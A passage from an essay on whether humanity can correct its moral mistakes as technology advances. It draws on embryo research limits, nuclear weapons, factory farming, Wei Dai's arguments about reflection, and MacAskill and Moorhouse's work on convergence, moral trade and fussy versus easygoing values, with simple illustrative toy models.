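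For a long time the 14-day limit barely restricted those scientists, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016, two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed a new limit of 28 days. A critic could say that the principle lasted only until it became inconvenient. Supporters of the change reply that studying the third and fourth weeks, which was not realistic in 1984, might help explain miscarriages and birth defects. That is a good reason to reconsider the limit, but people would find it persuasive whether or not the limit was right.

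Researchers have also made embryo-like structures from stem cells without fertilisation, so a limit set in days since fertilisation doesn't determine when research on these structures must stop.

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August 1945, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. Claude Eatherly, who flew a weather plane ahead of the Hiroshima bomber, is one of Anders's main examples. Compact reports that his part disturbed him no more than any other task. But he later exchanged letters with Anders about his guilt. President Truman's feelings also lagged behind the act, but only by days. According to the diary of a member of his cabinet, he said on 10 August that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission.

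A settled norm against using nuclear weapons took longer to form. In 1955, President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. By 1964, President Johnson was insisting that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon. No state has used one in war since Nagasaki, even against enemies that had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that deterrence alone cannot explain this restraint and that a moral taboo is part of the reason. On her account, people's moral judgement adapted to nuclear weapons within about two decades.

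Others give more credit to fear of retaliation, a shortage of suitable targets, or luck. Public opinion also casts doubt on the taboo. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city could save 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60% approved of a strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians. If people would support the same thing in a real war, the restraint has come more from governments than from the public's conscience. Campaigners for disarmament would add that keeping roughly 12,000 warheads and threatening to use them is itself a moral failure.

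Even on the favourable reading, this is an easier test than it looks. The bombs were unprecedented, but people already believed that killing civilians was wrong, and photographs soon showed what had happened to the victims. People could judge the bombings by a rule they already held, if they could bring themselves to apply it.

### Industrial animal farming

Buying a chicken feels much the same as it did a century ago, but the way farmers raise chickens has changed almost completely. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) lists antibiotics, the discovery of vitamins and the widespread use of animal vaccines as major causes of factory farming. Industrial methods also helped hide the animals' suffering from the public.

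People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. That is about ten times as many as in the early 1960s. Alison Mood and colleagues estimate that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019.

Public criticism of intensive farming began early. Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* described the farms to British readers in 1964, and Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* followed in 1975. Hopster and colleagues report changes since then, including strict European rules on animal experiments and a British law that recognises vertebrates as sentient. They also cite a 2015 survey in which nearly a third of Americans said animals should have the same rights as people. Yet only about one American in twenty is a vegetarian. Some respondents may have interpreted "the same rights" loosely, but many people seem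 to eat meat despite holding a view that condemns it, which is a mistake even if their present attitudes are the only standard.

People still disagree about this case after sixty years. Singer and many other philosophers consider industrial farming an enormous moral failure. Someone who thinks animals matter very little would disagree, as would many farmers, who point out that indoor housing protects animals from predators and bad weather. If Singer is right, industrial farming is the closest historical match to what Dai feared. Hardly anyone wished the animals harm, every purchase felt ordinary, and the number of animals grew tenfold while people argued about the practice.

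### Learning, corruption and luck

Researchers call technology's influence on moral beliefs and practices *technomoral change*. Danaher and Sætra list six ways it happens: technology can add options, make an option easier or harder to choose, make new relationships possible, change what people in a relationship expect of each other, shift the balance of power, or change how people perceive a situation. Swierstra compares morality to a force field in which many values pull at once, and a new device strengthens some and weakens others.

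These accounts explain why moral views change, but mostly leave open whether those views improve. Danaher and Sætra say they are discussing what people believe is right, which may differ from what is right. Hopster and colleagues set aside the question of progress. Swierstra, however, sees no reason to worry about technology's influence as such, and thinks it can improve morals, for example by enlarging the community of beings whose interests count.

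Contraception is probably the best-known example of technomoral change. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that it cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85% to less than 5%. Hopster and colleagues report that the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with sex before marriage rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s. If the rule against sex before marriage was right because it protected people from unwanted pregnancy and disease, those who relaxed it were responding sensibly to a change in the facts, but if chastity is valuable for its own sake, they were giving in to temptation. Under the old conditions, people could not tell which reason was the real one, because both supported the same rule.

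The plough had the opposite effect on gender norms. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than farming with hoes and is harder to combine with childcare, so it became mainly men's work. Hopster and colleagues draw on research by Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, which found that cultures that traditionally used the plough still have less equal gender norms and fewer women in paid work and parliament. The effect is small but remains after controlling for income, religion and many other factors. The division of labour once had a practical reason, but judgement failed to respond when the facts changed, and the effects remain in societies where few people farm.

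People can also adopt a better practice without improving their moral judgement. For most of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, European gentlemen fought duels with swords, which took years of training. Pistols required less skill and were easier for the middle class to obtain. Hopster and colleagues suggest that this helped to end duelling in Britain, because once tradesmen could duel, duelling no longer proved that a man was a gentleman. Historians disagree about how many tradesmen took part. But if the explanation is right, duelling declined partly because it had become vulgar, and someone who gave it up for that reason would be no better at judging other lethal customs.

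Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* raises a similar doubt about moral progress in general. The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that centuries of movement towards liberal values are evidence of an objective moral truth. In the post's imaginary dialogue, one character answers that people also became richer and healthier over those centuries, and that being principled is easy when you aren't tempted. She notes that slavery flourished in the part of the United States where cotton grew, and predicts that once somebody invents good artificial meat, everyone will suddenly respect animals and recoil from factory farming.

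Hopster and colleagues discuss the same possibility more sympathetically. Self-interest can stop people from asking whether a practice is wrong, so a tasty and affordable substitute might let them consider the evidence honestly for the first time. A moral concern that began when it became easy to act on could still be correct.

To tell whether people changed a moral view because they learned something or because the change was convenient, we can imagine the incentive disappearing. Suppose factories could make every organ that patients need. If doctors would still regard a patient without brain function as dead, their view does not depend on the demand for donors. If cultured meat became popular and then vanished from the shops, people who had learned something about animals would not simply go back to buying meat from the old farms. The test is imperfect, since people can stick to an error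 or abandon a truth under pressure. But it helps identify the changes to be suspicious of, which are those where the people who changed their minds gained and the people who might have lost could not object.

### A toy model of the pace

Brain death took about fifteen years to become established, the 14-day rule took twelve, and the argument about farm animals has lasted sixty. If technology produces new moral problems faster and faster, a society might have a growing number of them unsettled at once. The following model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured any of its quantities.

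Let s be the number of new moral problems that arise each year and m the share of the backlog B that people resolve each year. The backlog then changes at the rate

dB/dt = s − mB

If a constant number of new problems, s, arises each year and people resolve a fraction m of the backlog each year, the backlog settles at s/m, where people resolve as many problems as arise. With s = 1 and m = 0.05, the backlog settles at 20 problems, and each waits 20 years on average.

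Now suppose that s grows at a rate r of 3% a year. The backlog tends towards s/(m + r), which is 12.5 times the current value of s, and it grows at 3% a year as well. Starting from a backlog of 20, the model gives these figures:

| Years from now | New problems per year | Unresolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 25 | 2.1 | 29 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 57 |
| 100 | 20 | 251 |

In the model, each problem still remains open for 20 years on average, however many others there are. But the number of problems open at once grows, so errors have more chances to do damage before anyone corrects them. This is a more limited claim than the usual worry that technology is outrunning wisdom.

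A one-time increase in m does not stop this growth. If people doubled m to 0.1, the long-run backlog would be 38% smaller at any given date, but it would still reach the same size about 16 years later. Keeping the backlog at 20 would require m to grow by 3% a year too. At that rate, after 50 years people would have to settle a typical problem in about four and a half years.

The most doubtful assumption is that people always resolve the same share of the backlog, and so resolve more problems when it is larger. But committees, legislatures and newspapers have limited time. If people could settle only one problem a year, the backlog after 50 years would be 86 instead of 57. The model also treats all problems as equally important, although one like industrial farming could outweigh a hundred minor ones.

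It is hard to tell when a problem has been resolved. Nickel and colleagues found that people's private uncertainty about a technology eventually fades from the historical record, sometimes while the public controversy continues. This may be because people found an answer, or because the issue became so political that they stopped looking for one.

The value of s also depends on more than the number of inventions, because technology can create new problems as it solves old ones, and can also make problems disappear. Organ transplants became routine after death was redefined and the drug cyclosporin, which stops the body from rejecting a new organ, became available. Swierstra describes how the Netherlands has argued ever since about how to share out too few organs. Artificial organs might end that problem. An optimist about technology could reasonably expect s to grow slowly, or even to fall.

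The historical cases suggest several ways to raise m. People could start moral inquiry earlier. In the cases Nickel and colleagues studied, the record of moral inquiry begins well after the technology was introduced, sometimes several years later, whereas the Warnock committee set its limit three decades before anyone could reach it. Swierstra recommends writing scenarios about how a new device might change moral life and discussing them in public before the device arrives. A body that can turn an unfinished argument into a workable rule also helps, provided that people can reopen the question later. Evidence that reaches the public, such as hidden-camera footage from farms, makes a problem harder to ignore. Artificial intelligence might increase both s and m.

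Affordable alternatives may matter as much as any of these. Hopster and colleagues cite the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that wage labour helped the campaign against slavery because critics could point to it as a workable substitute. By the same argument, how quickly people correct their treatment of farm animals would depend partly on how soon someone develops a good meat substitute.

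## Whether reflection corrects the errors

Reflection, meaning explicit reasoning and discussion about what to value, is the main way people could notice a moral mistake before living through its results. Dai listed it as one of humans' built-in safety mechanisms. If it works well and quickly enough, premise 4 of the human-safety argument is false, and unreliable intuitions matter much less. But some people think reflection is itself the danger.

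### Gut feeling and argument

One of them was cousin_it, the reader who prompted Dai's example of the creatures in the game. cousin_it thought that reasoning can lead people almost anywhere and that basic instincts restrain it. Someone might conclude from a grand theory of society that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, yet still have a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience and cannot be trusted outside it. He admitted that reflection often goes wrong too, but saw no remedy except learning to reflect better. He later suggested treating gut feeling and reasoning as safety checks on each other.

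The two examples conflict less than they seem to. Mass killing is a familiar kind of act, even if the theory that recommends it is new, while deleting one of two identical creatures is unfamiliar, and instinct is better suited to judging familiar acts. The check's usefulness depends on how accurate each judge is and whether they make the same mistakes. The figures below are invented and concern yes-or-no questions.

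| Gut feeling is wrong | Reasoning is wrong | Their errors | They disagree | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Independent | 32% | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | Correlated (0.5) | 16% | 12% |
| 50% | 20% | Independent | 50% | 10% |

In the first row, a conflict between gut feeling and reasoning is a valuable warning, because it raises the chance that reasoning is wrong from 20% to 50%. In the second, people tend to reason towards what they already feel, so they get half as many warnings and three times as many mistakes go unnoticed. In the third, gut feeling is no better than a coin toss, as Dai suspects it is in very strange situations. It conflicts with reasoning half the time, but reasoning is wrong in 20% of those cases, the same as in the rest, so a conflict gives no information about whether reasoning is wrong.

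Dai described these weaknesses in his 2018 exchange with Rohin Shah. People feel confused when gut feeling and reasoning conflict, which gives them a chance to stop. But both can be wrong in the same direction, or a person can be so sure of one that it overrides the other. Someone who notices the conflict may still not know which choice is safe.

Shah trusted explicit reasoning more than intuition because of its record in new environments. Dai accepted that reasoning might eventually reach correct moral judgements, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. He expected it to be wrong very often before then, and thought perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever get there. He also thought reasoning has its own adversarial examples, which are arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where people had exploited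 this weakness in others. Shah agreed on balance, though he found this point less clear than the one about intuitions.

Most of the record Shah appealed to comes from practical and scientific problems, where bad reasoning soon leads to visible failures, such as a bridge falling down. People could go on indefinitely believing a bad argument about what they owe to copies of themselves, because there may be no such failure to reveal the mistake.

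### Morality as a contest for status

Good reasoning also does not help people who do not use it to look for their own mistakes. In 2021, Dai wrote that many AI safety researchers seem to imagine everyone as a moral philosopher who suspects they are confused about morality and is eager to find out what they really value. He thought that Will Storr's book *The Status Game* described most people more accurately. Storr describes morality as a contest in which people gain standing by displaying virtue, under rules that differ between societies and feel like facts to the people who live by them. Marie Stopes, a birth-control campaigner whom readers of *The Guardian* voted Woman of the Millennium, also wanted to stop people she considered unfit from having children. The writer Arthur Koestler recalled that when he joined the Communist Party, everything seemed to make sense and his doubts disappeared.

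*Is most narrative art just a series of status games?* quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks people mostly invent moral arguments after the fact, to justify themselves and defend their side.

If people come by their moral views this way, reasoning from those views may lead them to terrible conclusions. Dai imagined people asking an AI to help them become more moral, when part of what they wanted was to have fewer doubts about their existing beliefs. An AI that did as they asked would entrench their mistakes. He wrote that part of him feared many futures in which AI does what people want more than a future in which it wipes out all life. He later explained that this was the part concerned with himself and with preventing suffering, while the part that wanted as much well-being as possible worried about waste.

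One commenter replied that philosophers also compete for status, but in a group that awards it differently, and Dai agreed. This makes the theory less gloomy than it first appears, because the effects of competition depend on what it rewards. Scientists also compete for prestige, and they discover a great deal when it goes to people whose results hold up. Moral debate has no close equivalent of a repeatable experiment, but a group could still give more credit for admitting a mistake than for sounding certain.

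The same commenter also doubted that status determines what people value. In the commenter's view, people's real values are largely inherited and hard to change, and competing for status only affects which values they claim to have. An AI that served people's real values could then give each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as they liked. The commenter regarded this as a minimum rather than an ideal. Dai asked how isolation would suit people who spend much of their lives competing for status, and what would stop them from simulating their enemies to punish them or creating inferiors to dominate. The commenter would forbid copying existing people without their consent but accepted that some utopias might contain new people made to be dominated, and defended this only as better than extinction.

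The evidence for the status theory is thin. In one later discussion, a critic complained that writers on status rarely define it and can dismiss anyone who denies caring about it as self-deceived, so nothing could count against the theory. Dai agreed that the idea was not very scientific or well studied. Storr's evidence includes a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. But a woman who gives her sister a kidney can hardly do so anonymously, even if she cares little about her reputation. Dai's worry depends on little more than the claim that many people are not looking for moral mistakes, and the theory is probably right about that.

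### What a basin of attraction would require

People who start with bad values could still end up with good ones if reflection tended to reduce their mistakes. Dai considered this possibility in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). A *basin of attraction* is a set of starting points that all lead to the same end, just as a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Paul Christiano had argued that AI systems that cooperate with correction have a broad basin of attraction. Such a system may have only a rough idea of what its overseer wants, but that idea includes the overseer's wish for it to become more accurate.

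Dai pointed out that the overseer may themselves have a distorted version of their true values. Correcting the AI until it matches the overseer would not remove that distortion. The two of them together can reach the right values only if there is also a broad basin of attraction around those values.

Some of the distortions he listed are ordinary moral errors, such as giving too much weight to a current religion or ideology. Others affect how people correct errors. Powerful people often choose advisers who agree with them, and many groups admire certainty and punish dissent. People may also make innocent mistakes about new dangers, for example by misjudging which exotic experiences are safe or which changes to their own minds they can undo.

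Bad habits of reflection can do more damage than bad values. Let e be the size of the error in someone's values and h a measure of how bad their habits of reflection are. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of reflection multiplies e by 0.5 + h. A person with e = 1 and h = 0.1 has very mistaken values but reflects well, and after ten rounds their error is 0.006. Another person starts with nearly correct values, at e = 0.05, but has h = 0.6, and after ten rounds their error has grown to 0.13. In this model, reflection reduces the error only if h is below 0.5, whatever the error's initial size. Someone who admires certainty is also unlikely to see their bad habits of reflection as a fault that needs correcting.

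A reader of Dai's post guessed that the basin is broad if people are careful in the right way, though very wide along some dimensions and very narrow along others. The reader imagined a process that checks its own reasoning for mistakes, using its best current idea of what a mistake is. If it began close enough to good reasoning, it might remove errors faster than it introduced them. The reader thought people were less likely to be wrong about broad principles of learning than about particular moral questions, because they can observe which principles are useful in practice.

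Dai asked how likely humanity was to be that careful. He generously estimated that the equivalent of three people were working full-time on how AI risk is affected by people's philosophical reasoning or by their preferences about their own future values. About ten years earlier, some people had been optimistic about AI risk because they expected efforts to reduce it to grow quickly as powerful AI came closer. Dai thought efforts were growing this way in some technical safety work but not on these questions, and he was puzzled that almost nobody else seemed as worried as he was.

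Another reader noted that people would be correcting AI systems while living in a society that those systems had helped to build, so the people and the systems would keep changing each other. Over several generations, this could lead to quite different stable outcomes, even if every step looked good to the people who took it. The reader wanted a way to tell whether descendants we disapprove of are wiser than us or damaged, and suggested asking whether they could still survive as hunter-gatherers. People who spend their lives stimulating an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre would fail this test. It is a sensible check for helplessness but a poor one for moral error, because a cruel society might pass it.

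*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* is more hopeful about AI. It argues that a system built to learn human values will converge on them if it starts close enough. It defines success by the decisions people would agree with if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. This is a version of idealised values, so the argument assumes that people's reflection leads somewhere definite, which is the point Dai had asked about.

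### Whether moral progress is evidence of correction

The abolition of slavery is the best-known example of people correcting an enormous moral mistake. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800, and no country officially permits it today. Britain's part in this change is hard to explain as mere convenience, because the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years.

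Michael Huemer argues that liberal values are spreading because they are true, citing the abolition of slavery, the spread of democracy and women's rights, and the decline of torture. The strength of his argument depends on how many societies adopted these values independently. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that many countries gave up slavery under British pressure. They also note that the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when it faced intense pressure from the American government and its president received a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and their disapproval may be sincere, but it is not independent evidence that polygamy is wrong.

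The imaginary dialogue in Slate Star Codex has a lighter version of this objection. Important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear neckties, but nobody concludes that ties are objectively correct. A character adds that an observer in 1750, after three centuries of European conquest, could have inferred that history was moving towards the moral truth of colonialism.

The economist Robin Hanson instead attributes the trend to wealth. In passages that Slate Star Codex quotes, he says that one of the two main ways national values vary is closely tied to a nation's average wealth. Richer nations have more liberal values, nations become more liberal as they get richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in values. Yet within a nation, the people who hold these values most strongly are not richer than their neighbours. Hanson concludes that a society's wealth shapes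 its values much more than the reverse.

Huemer replied that evolution is unlikely to have produced a gene that makes people liberal only in rich societies, since nearly all human ancestors lived in poor ones. This reply is not strong, because people can behave differently in different circumstances without having a gene for switching between the behaviours. The dialogue gives the example of people taking the plane when they are in a hurry and the bus when they are short of money. It also suggests a mechanism that evolution could well have produced. Where disease is common, people have good reason to avoid strangers and to keep strict rules about sex and cleanliness, and sanitation and antibiotics weaken those reasons. This could explain some changes in sexual morality and in attitudes to foreigners, though one of the characters objects that it does little to explain slavery.

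Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a similar account in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that people develop a narrow, suspicious morality when they sense threats such as disease or hostile neighbours, and can develop a more inclusive one when they feel safe. They also think that people can question and revise the rules they grew up with, and that safety makes this easier. If so, wealth may allow reflection to work, and the two are not competing explanations. Hanson's correlations are compatible with both accounts. People might still lose this kind of progress if they felt threatened again.

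The human-safety argument depends less on whether past moral progress was real than on whether its causes will continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that prevailing views on slavery and civil rights have improved. But if liberal values spread because they suited industrial economies, the trend may stop once machines do most of the work. If they spread because victims protested, went on strike and persuaded others, the same process will not help beings who cannot do those things, such as farmed chickens. People may one day be able to design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain.

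How much progress there has been also depends on the standard we judge it by. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being could see the trend toward smaller families as an enormous loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the United States would have more than a billion people if its birth rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Many readers will find this complaint strange, but their values are themselves a product of the trend.

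### How much people disagree now

Professional philosophers spend more time reflecting on morality than almost anyone, yet they still disagree about it. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of nearly 1,800 philosophers, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character; 32% towards theories based on duties; and 31% towards judging by consequences. Most (62%) favoured moral realism, but 26% rejected it.

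These figures may exaggerate how much philosophers disagree in practice. All three theories imply that slavery is wrong and that most promises should be kept, and philosophers tend to work on the questions that remain in dispute. But the theories give different answers in unfamiliar cases, where their supporters would most need reflection to have produced agreement.

The disagreement may be far deeper among the general public. Dai cites a survey in several countries that asked what share of all people deserve to suffer unbearable pain forever. By his reading, a quarter of respondents in China answered 58% or more, and the results were similar in three other countries. He found this so extreme that he suspected the data had been mixed up or people had answered at random.

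Random answers could explain part of the result. If careless respondents choose any number from 0 to 100 with equal probability, 42% of them will choose 58 or more. They would have to make up about 60% of the sample to produce the whole result. But careless people may favour high numbers or misunderstand the question. The researchers had also filtered their samples for quality. After they clarified their results, Dai still thought that the Chinese participants had answered much less carefully than the British and American ones, and that even the filtered data might be noisier for China. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable.

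If even a few per cent of people hold such a view after careful thought, their idea of a good future is very different from everyone else's. Some may hold it as part of a religion, and might give it up if they lost their faith. Others may simply want wrongdoers to suffer, and better information would not necessarily change that.

### Why advice and abundance may not be enough

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about, supposing nothing prevented them from acting on it. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and they doubt that most people would aim at that range.

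MacAskill and Moorhouse are not reassured by how much people agree today. People with very different outlooks all want health and wealth, but partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will start to pursue what they want for its own sake. Hardly anyone has yet taken moral reflection far, and people's views may diverge widely as they do. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to people who set off walking from the same place in different directions, who are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

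If there are moral facts, people might discover them and still not act on them. The truth could be alien and demanding. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, those who suspect that the truth is demanding have a reason not to find out. If belief doesn't automatically motivate them, they can accept the truth and carry on as before, just as many people now believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

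If there are no moral facts, different people will agree after reflection only if they happen to reach the same place. Even two people who both came to want as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. If ten such questions are open and the two have an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each, they have only about an 11% chance of agreeing on all ten. How much a disagreement matters depends on whether it ruins the outcome or only makes it slightly worse. On the narrow-target assumption, a single disagreement could remove most of the outcome's value by one of their standards.

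Very capable AI advisers would correct many factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would help, but that people might not want the advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their views, and ask them how to put those views into practice rather than whether they are wrong. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that years of ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway. An adviser also could not always explain its conclusions, just as it would be hard to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest, however good the arguments.

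The evidence so far is discouraging for the idea that wealth might make people more generous because they eventually run out of things to buy for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the world's billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Future technology may also give rich people many more ways to spend money on themselves.

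Dai was even more pessimistic, writing in 2026 that the vast majority of people seem to lack both the raw mental ability and the philosophical tradition needed to reflect well on their values. People also disagree about which arguments are better, so a society cannot simply arrange for the best ones to win. He thought the remedy would have to include a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about such questions, one convincing enough for everyone to accept.

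His claim about ability is hard to assess because it presupposes a way to tell good reflection from bad. A critic of Dai's confidence in careful thinking argued that most academic philosophy is bad and often worse than ordinary people's first impressions. Most philosophers of religion, for instance, believe in God, probably because belief influenced their choice of subject. The trolley problem experiments also support this criticism, since the order of the cases swayed philosophers as easily as everyone else. Good reflection may be rare, but the people who reflect most are not necessarily the ones who do it well.

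### Trade between people who disagree

People who never agree may still be able to bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, both think the world has improved. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider such *moral trade* a more realistic route to a very good future than general agreement, because it requires only a minority, possibly as small as one person in a million, to have the right values.

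How much this minority gains depends on what the others want. Suppose it controls 1% of all resources and wants as much of some good as possible. If the other 99% belongs to people who would be content with a flourishing Milky Way, the minority might get nearly all the other galaxies in exchange for something those people care about more. But if the others also want as much as possible of something different, nobody has anything to spare, and the minority stays close to 1%. Similar values don't always make bargaining easier. Two groups that both prize worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

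People who can bargain can also make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he pays her. Bob then loses whether he gives in or not. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if terrible things count for more than good ones, carrying out even a small number of such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Trade also fails if a majority bans what a minority most wants, or if a few people hold all the power, since they might all lack the right values.

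MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. Both figures are personal judgements, and they assume that only a narrow range of futures would come close to the best possible one. Someone who would count a world much better than today's as a success, even if it fell far short of the best possible, has less reason for pessimism.

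Trade cannot fully replace reflection, because people bargain for what they believe they value at the time. A group that does not yet care about digital minds might trade away its say in how others treat them, and start to care only after the contract is binding.

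## How a moral mistake becomes a lasting loss

A serious moral mistake may cause little long-term loss if it affects only a small part of what matters, or if people correct it after a few decades. We can estimate the expected permanent loss from a moral question by multiplying three numbers: the chance that people answer it wrongly, the share of the future's value that depends on it, and the chance that nobody ever corrects the error. If these are 20%, 50% and 30%, the expected loss is 3% of the future's value. Experiments and history are mostly evidence about how often people judge wrongly. It is harder to observe how much depends on each judgement and how long an error can last.

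### How much one flaw can cost

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), discusses how much value is at stake. It uses a scale on which human extinction without a worthwhile successor counts as 0, and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, counts as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. On this scale, a *mostly great* future is worth at least 0.5 and a *eutopia* at least 0.9.

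This is a demanding scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives. They can do almost anything that does not harm others, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would call that a triumph. To deny that it is even mostly great, one has to think that a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitively obvious, but they end up believing something close to it. (They add that someone could consider the gamble better and still think it wrong to take.)

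Their main reason is that such a utopia could have an enormous flaw without making anyone in it unhappy. Its population might be far too small, but nobody would miss the people who were never born. Its inhabitants might own digital minds as people now own software, and treat them much worse than they should. They might instead give digital minds the vote and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not say which answers are right. They think there is often no option that would turn out well on every reasonable moral view.

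Philosophers disagree, for example, about what wellbeing is. Some think it consists of pleasant experiences, others think it consists of getting what one wants, and others add goods such as knowledge and friendship. This disagreement has not mattered much yet, because all of them can agree to give people money, education and medical care. But a civilisation that can design minds could create beings who feel constant bliss and have no friends, knowledge or freedom. Creating anything else might be a tremendous waste of resources if only experience matters, but a universe of such beings could be missing nearly everything of value if other things matter too.

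Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. Someone with good health, a loving family and plenty of money may still have a poor life if they are severely depressed. In one toy model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is their product. The factors average 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034.

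If people face ten moral questions and have an 80% chance of answering each correctly, the share of the possible value they can expect depends on how errors combine. If a single error destroys all value, the expected share is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each error halves what is left, each question multiplies the expected share by 0.9, giving 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each question contributes a separate tenth of the value, the expected share is 80%.

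These figures assume that getting one question right has no bearing on the others, which is doubtful. A society that welcomes criticism will probably do better on all ten. Suppose there is an even chance that a society reasons well, with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, or badly, with a 65% chance. The average is still 80%, but the expected share changes:

| Effect of errors | Independent answers | Good or bad reasoners | All right or all wrong |
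|---|---|---|---|
| Any error destroys everything | 11% | 31% | 80% |
| Each error halves the value | 35% | 46% | 80% |
| The questions add up separately | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the top row, a single mistake is enough to ruin a future, so correlated answers raise the expected share by gathering the mistakes into fewer futures. Improving how a society reasons in general would then be very valuable, because a society that reasons well would expect to keep 60% of the possible value, and one that reasons badly only about 1%.

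### Which moral views make the target narrow

We cannot tell from the arithmetic which row of the table is correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse try to find out by asking which moral views are *fussy*, meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and which are *easygoing*.

On some moral views, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views a civilisation that never leaves the Milky Way would miss almost all the value it could create. Expanding would not be enough, because a few uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value than the rest. People would have to find these uses and devote most of their resources to them.

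There may be a limit to how good a future can be, so that beyond some point more good things hardly matter. Even then, a tiny share of bad things could prevent a mostly great future, depending on how we weigh good against bad. Suppose we count the two separately, apply a similar limit to each, and set the limits low enough that one utopian solar system gets halfway to the limit on good. One solar system of misery then does as much harm as the utopia does good. If a civilisation spread across 10²² stars, one such solar system would be enough to prevent a mostly great future, though it would make up only one part in 10²² of the whole.

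They could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. This makes the view easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. If millions of galaxies of flourishing exactly balanced a million galaxies of misery, the whole would be no better than extinction, yet adding one utopian solar system would make it mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be right. But the main fussy view has strange consequences too. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that absurd has a good reason to reject the view, just as Moorhouse and MacAskill have a reason to reject easygoing views.

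People who are unsure which moral view is right also can't simply take an average. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, someone gives equal credence to three views. The first values the common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and the other two value it at 0.8, so the average is about 0.53, just enough for a mostly great future. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gap is more plausibly larger on the first view, which sets no limit on value. That view would then count for more and pull the average down.

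### Fragile values and other people

Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a more dramatic claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009), that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherited human morals reliably and in detail. He argued that losing just one dimension of value could be enough to cause this. If future minds kept every human value except the dislike of boredom, they might replay one perfect experience for ever. If they stopped caring whether their experiences were real, they might spend their lives in pleasant illusions. Yudkowsky thought several possible losses would be this destructive, though not all of them.

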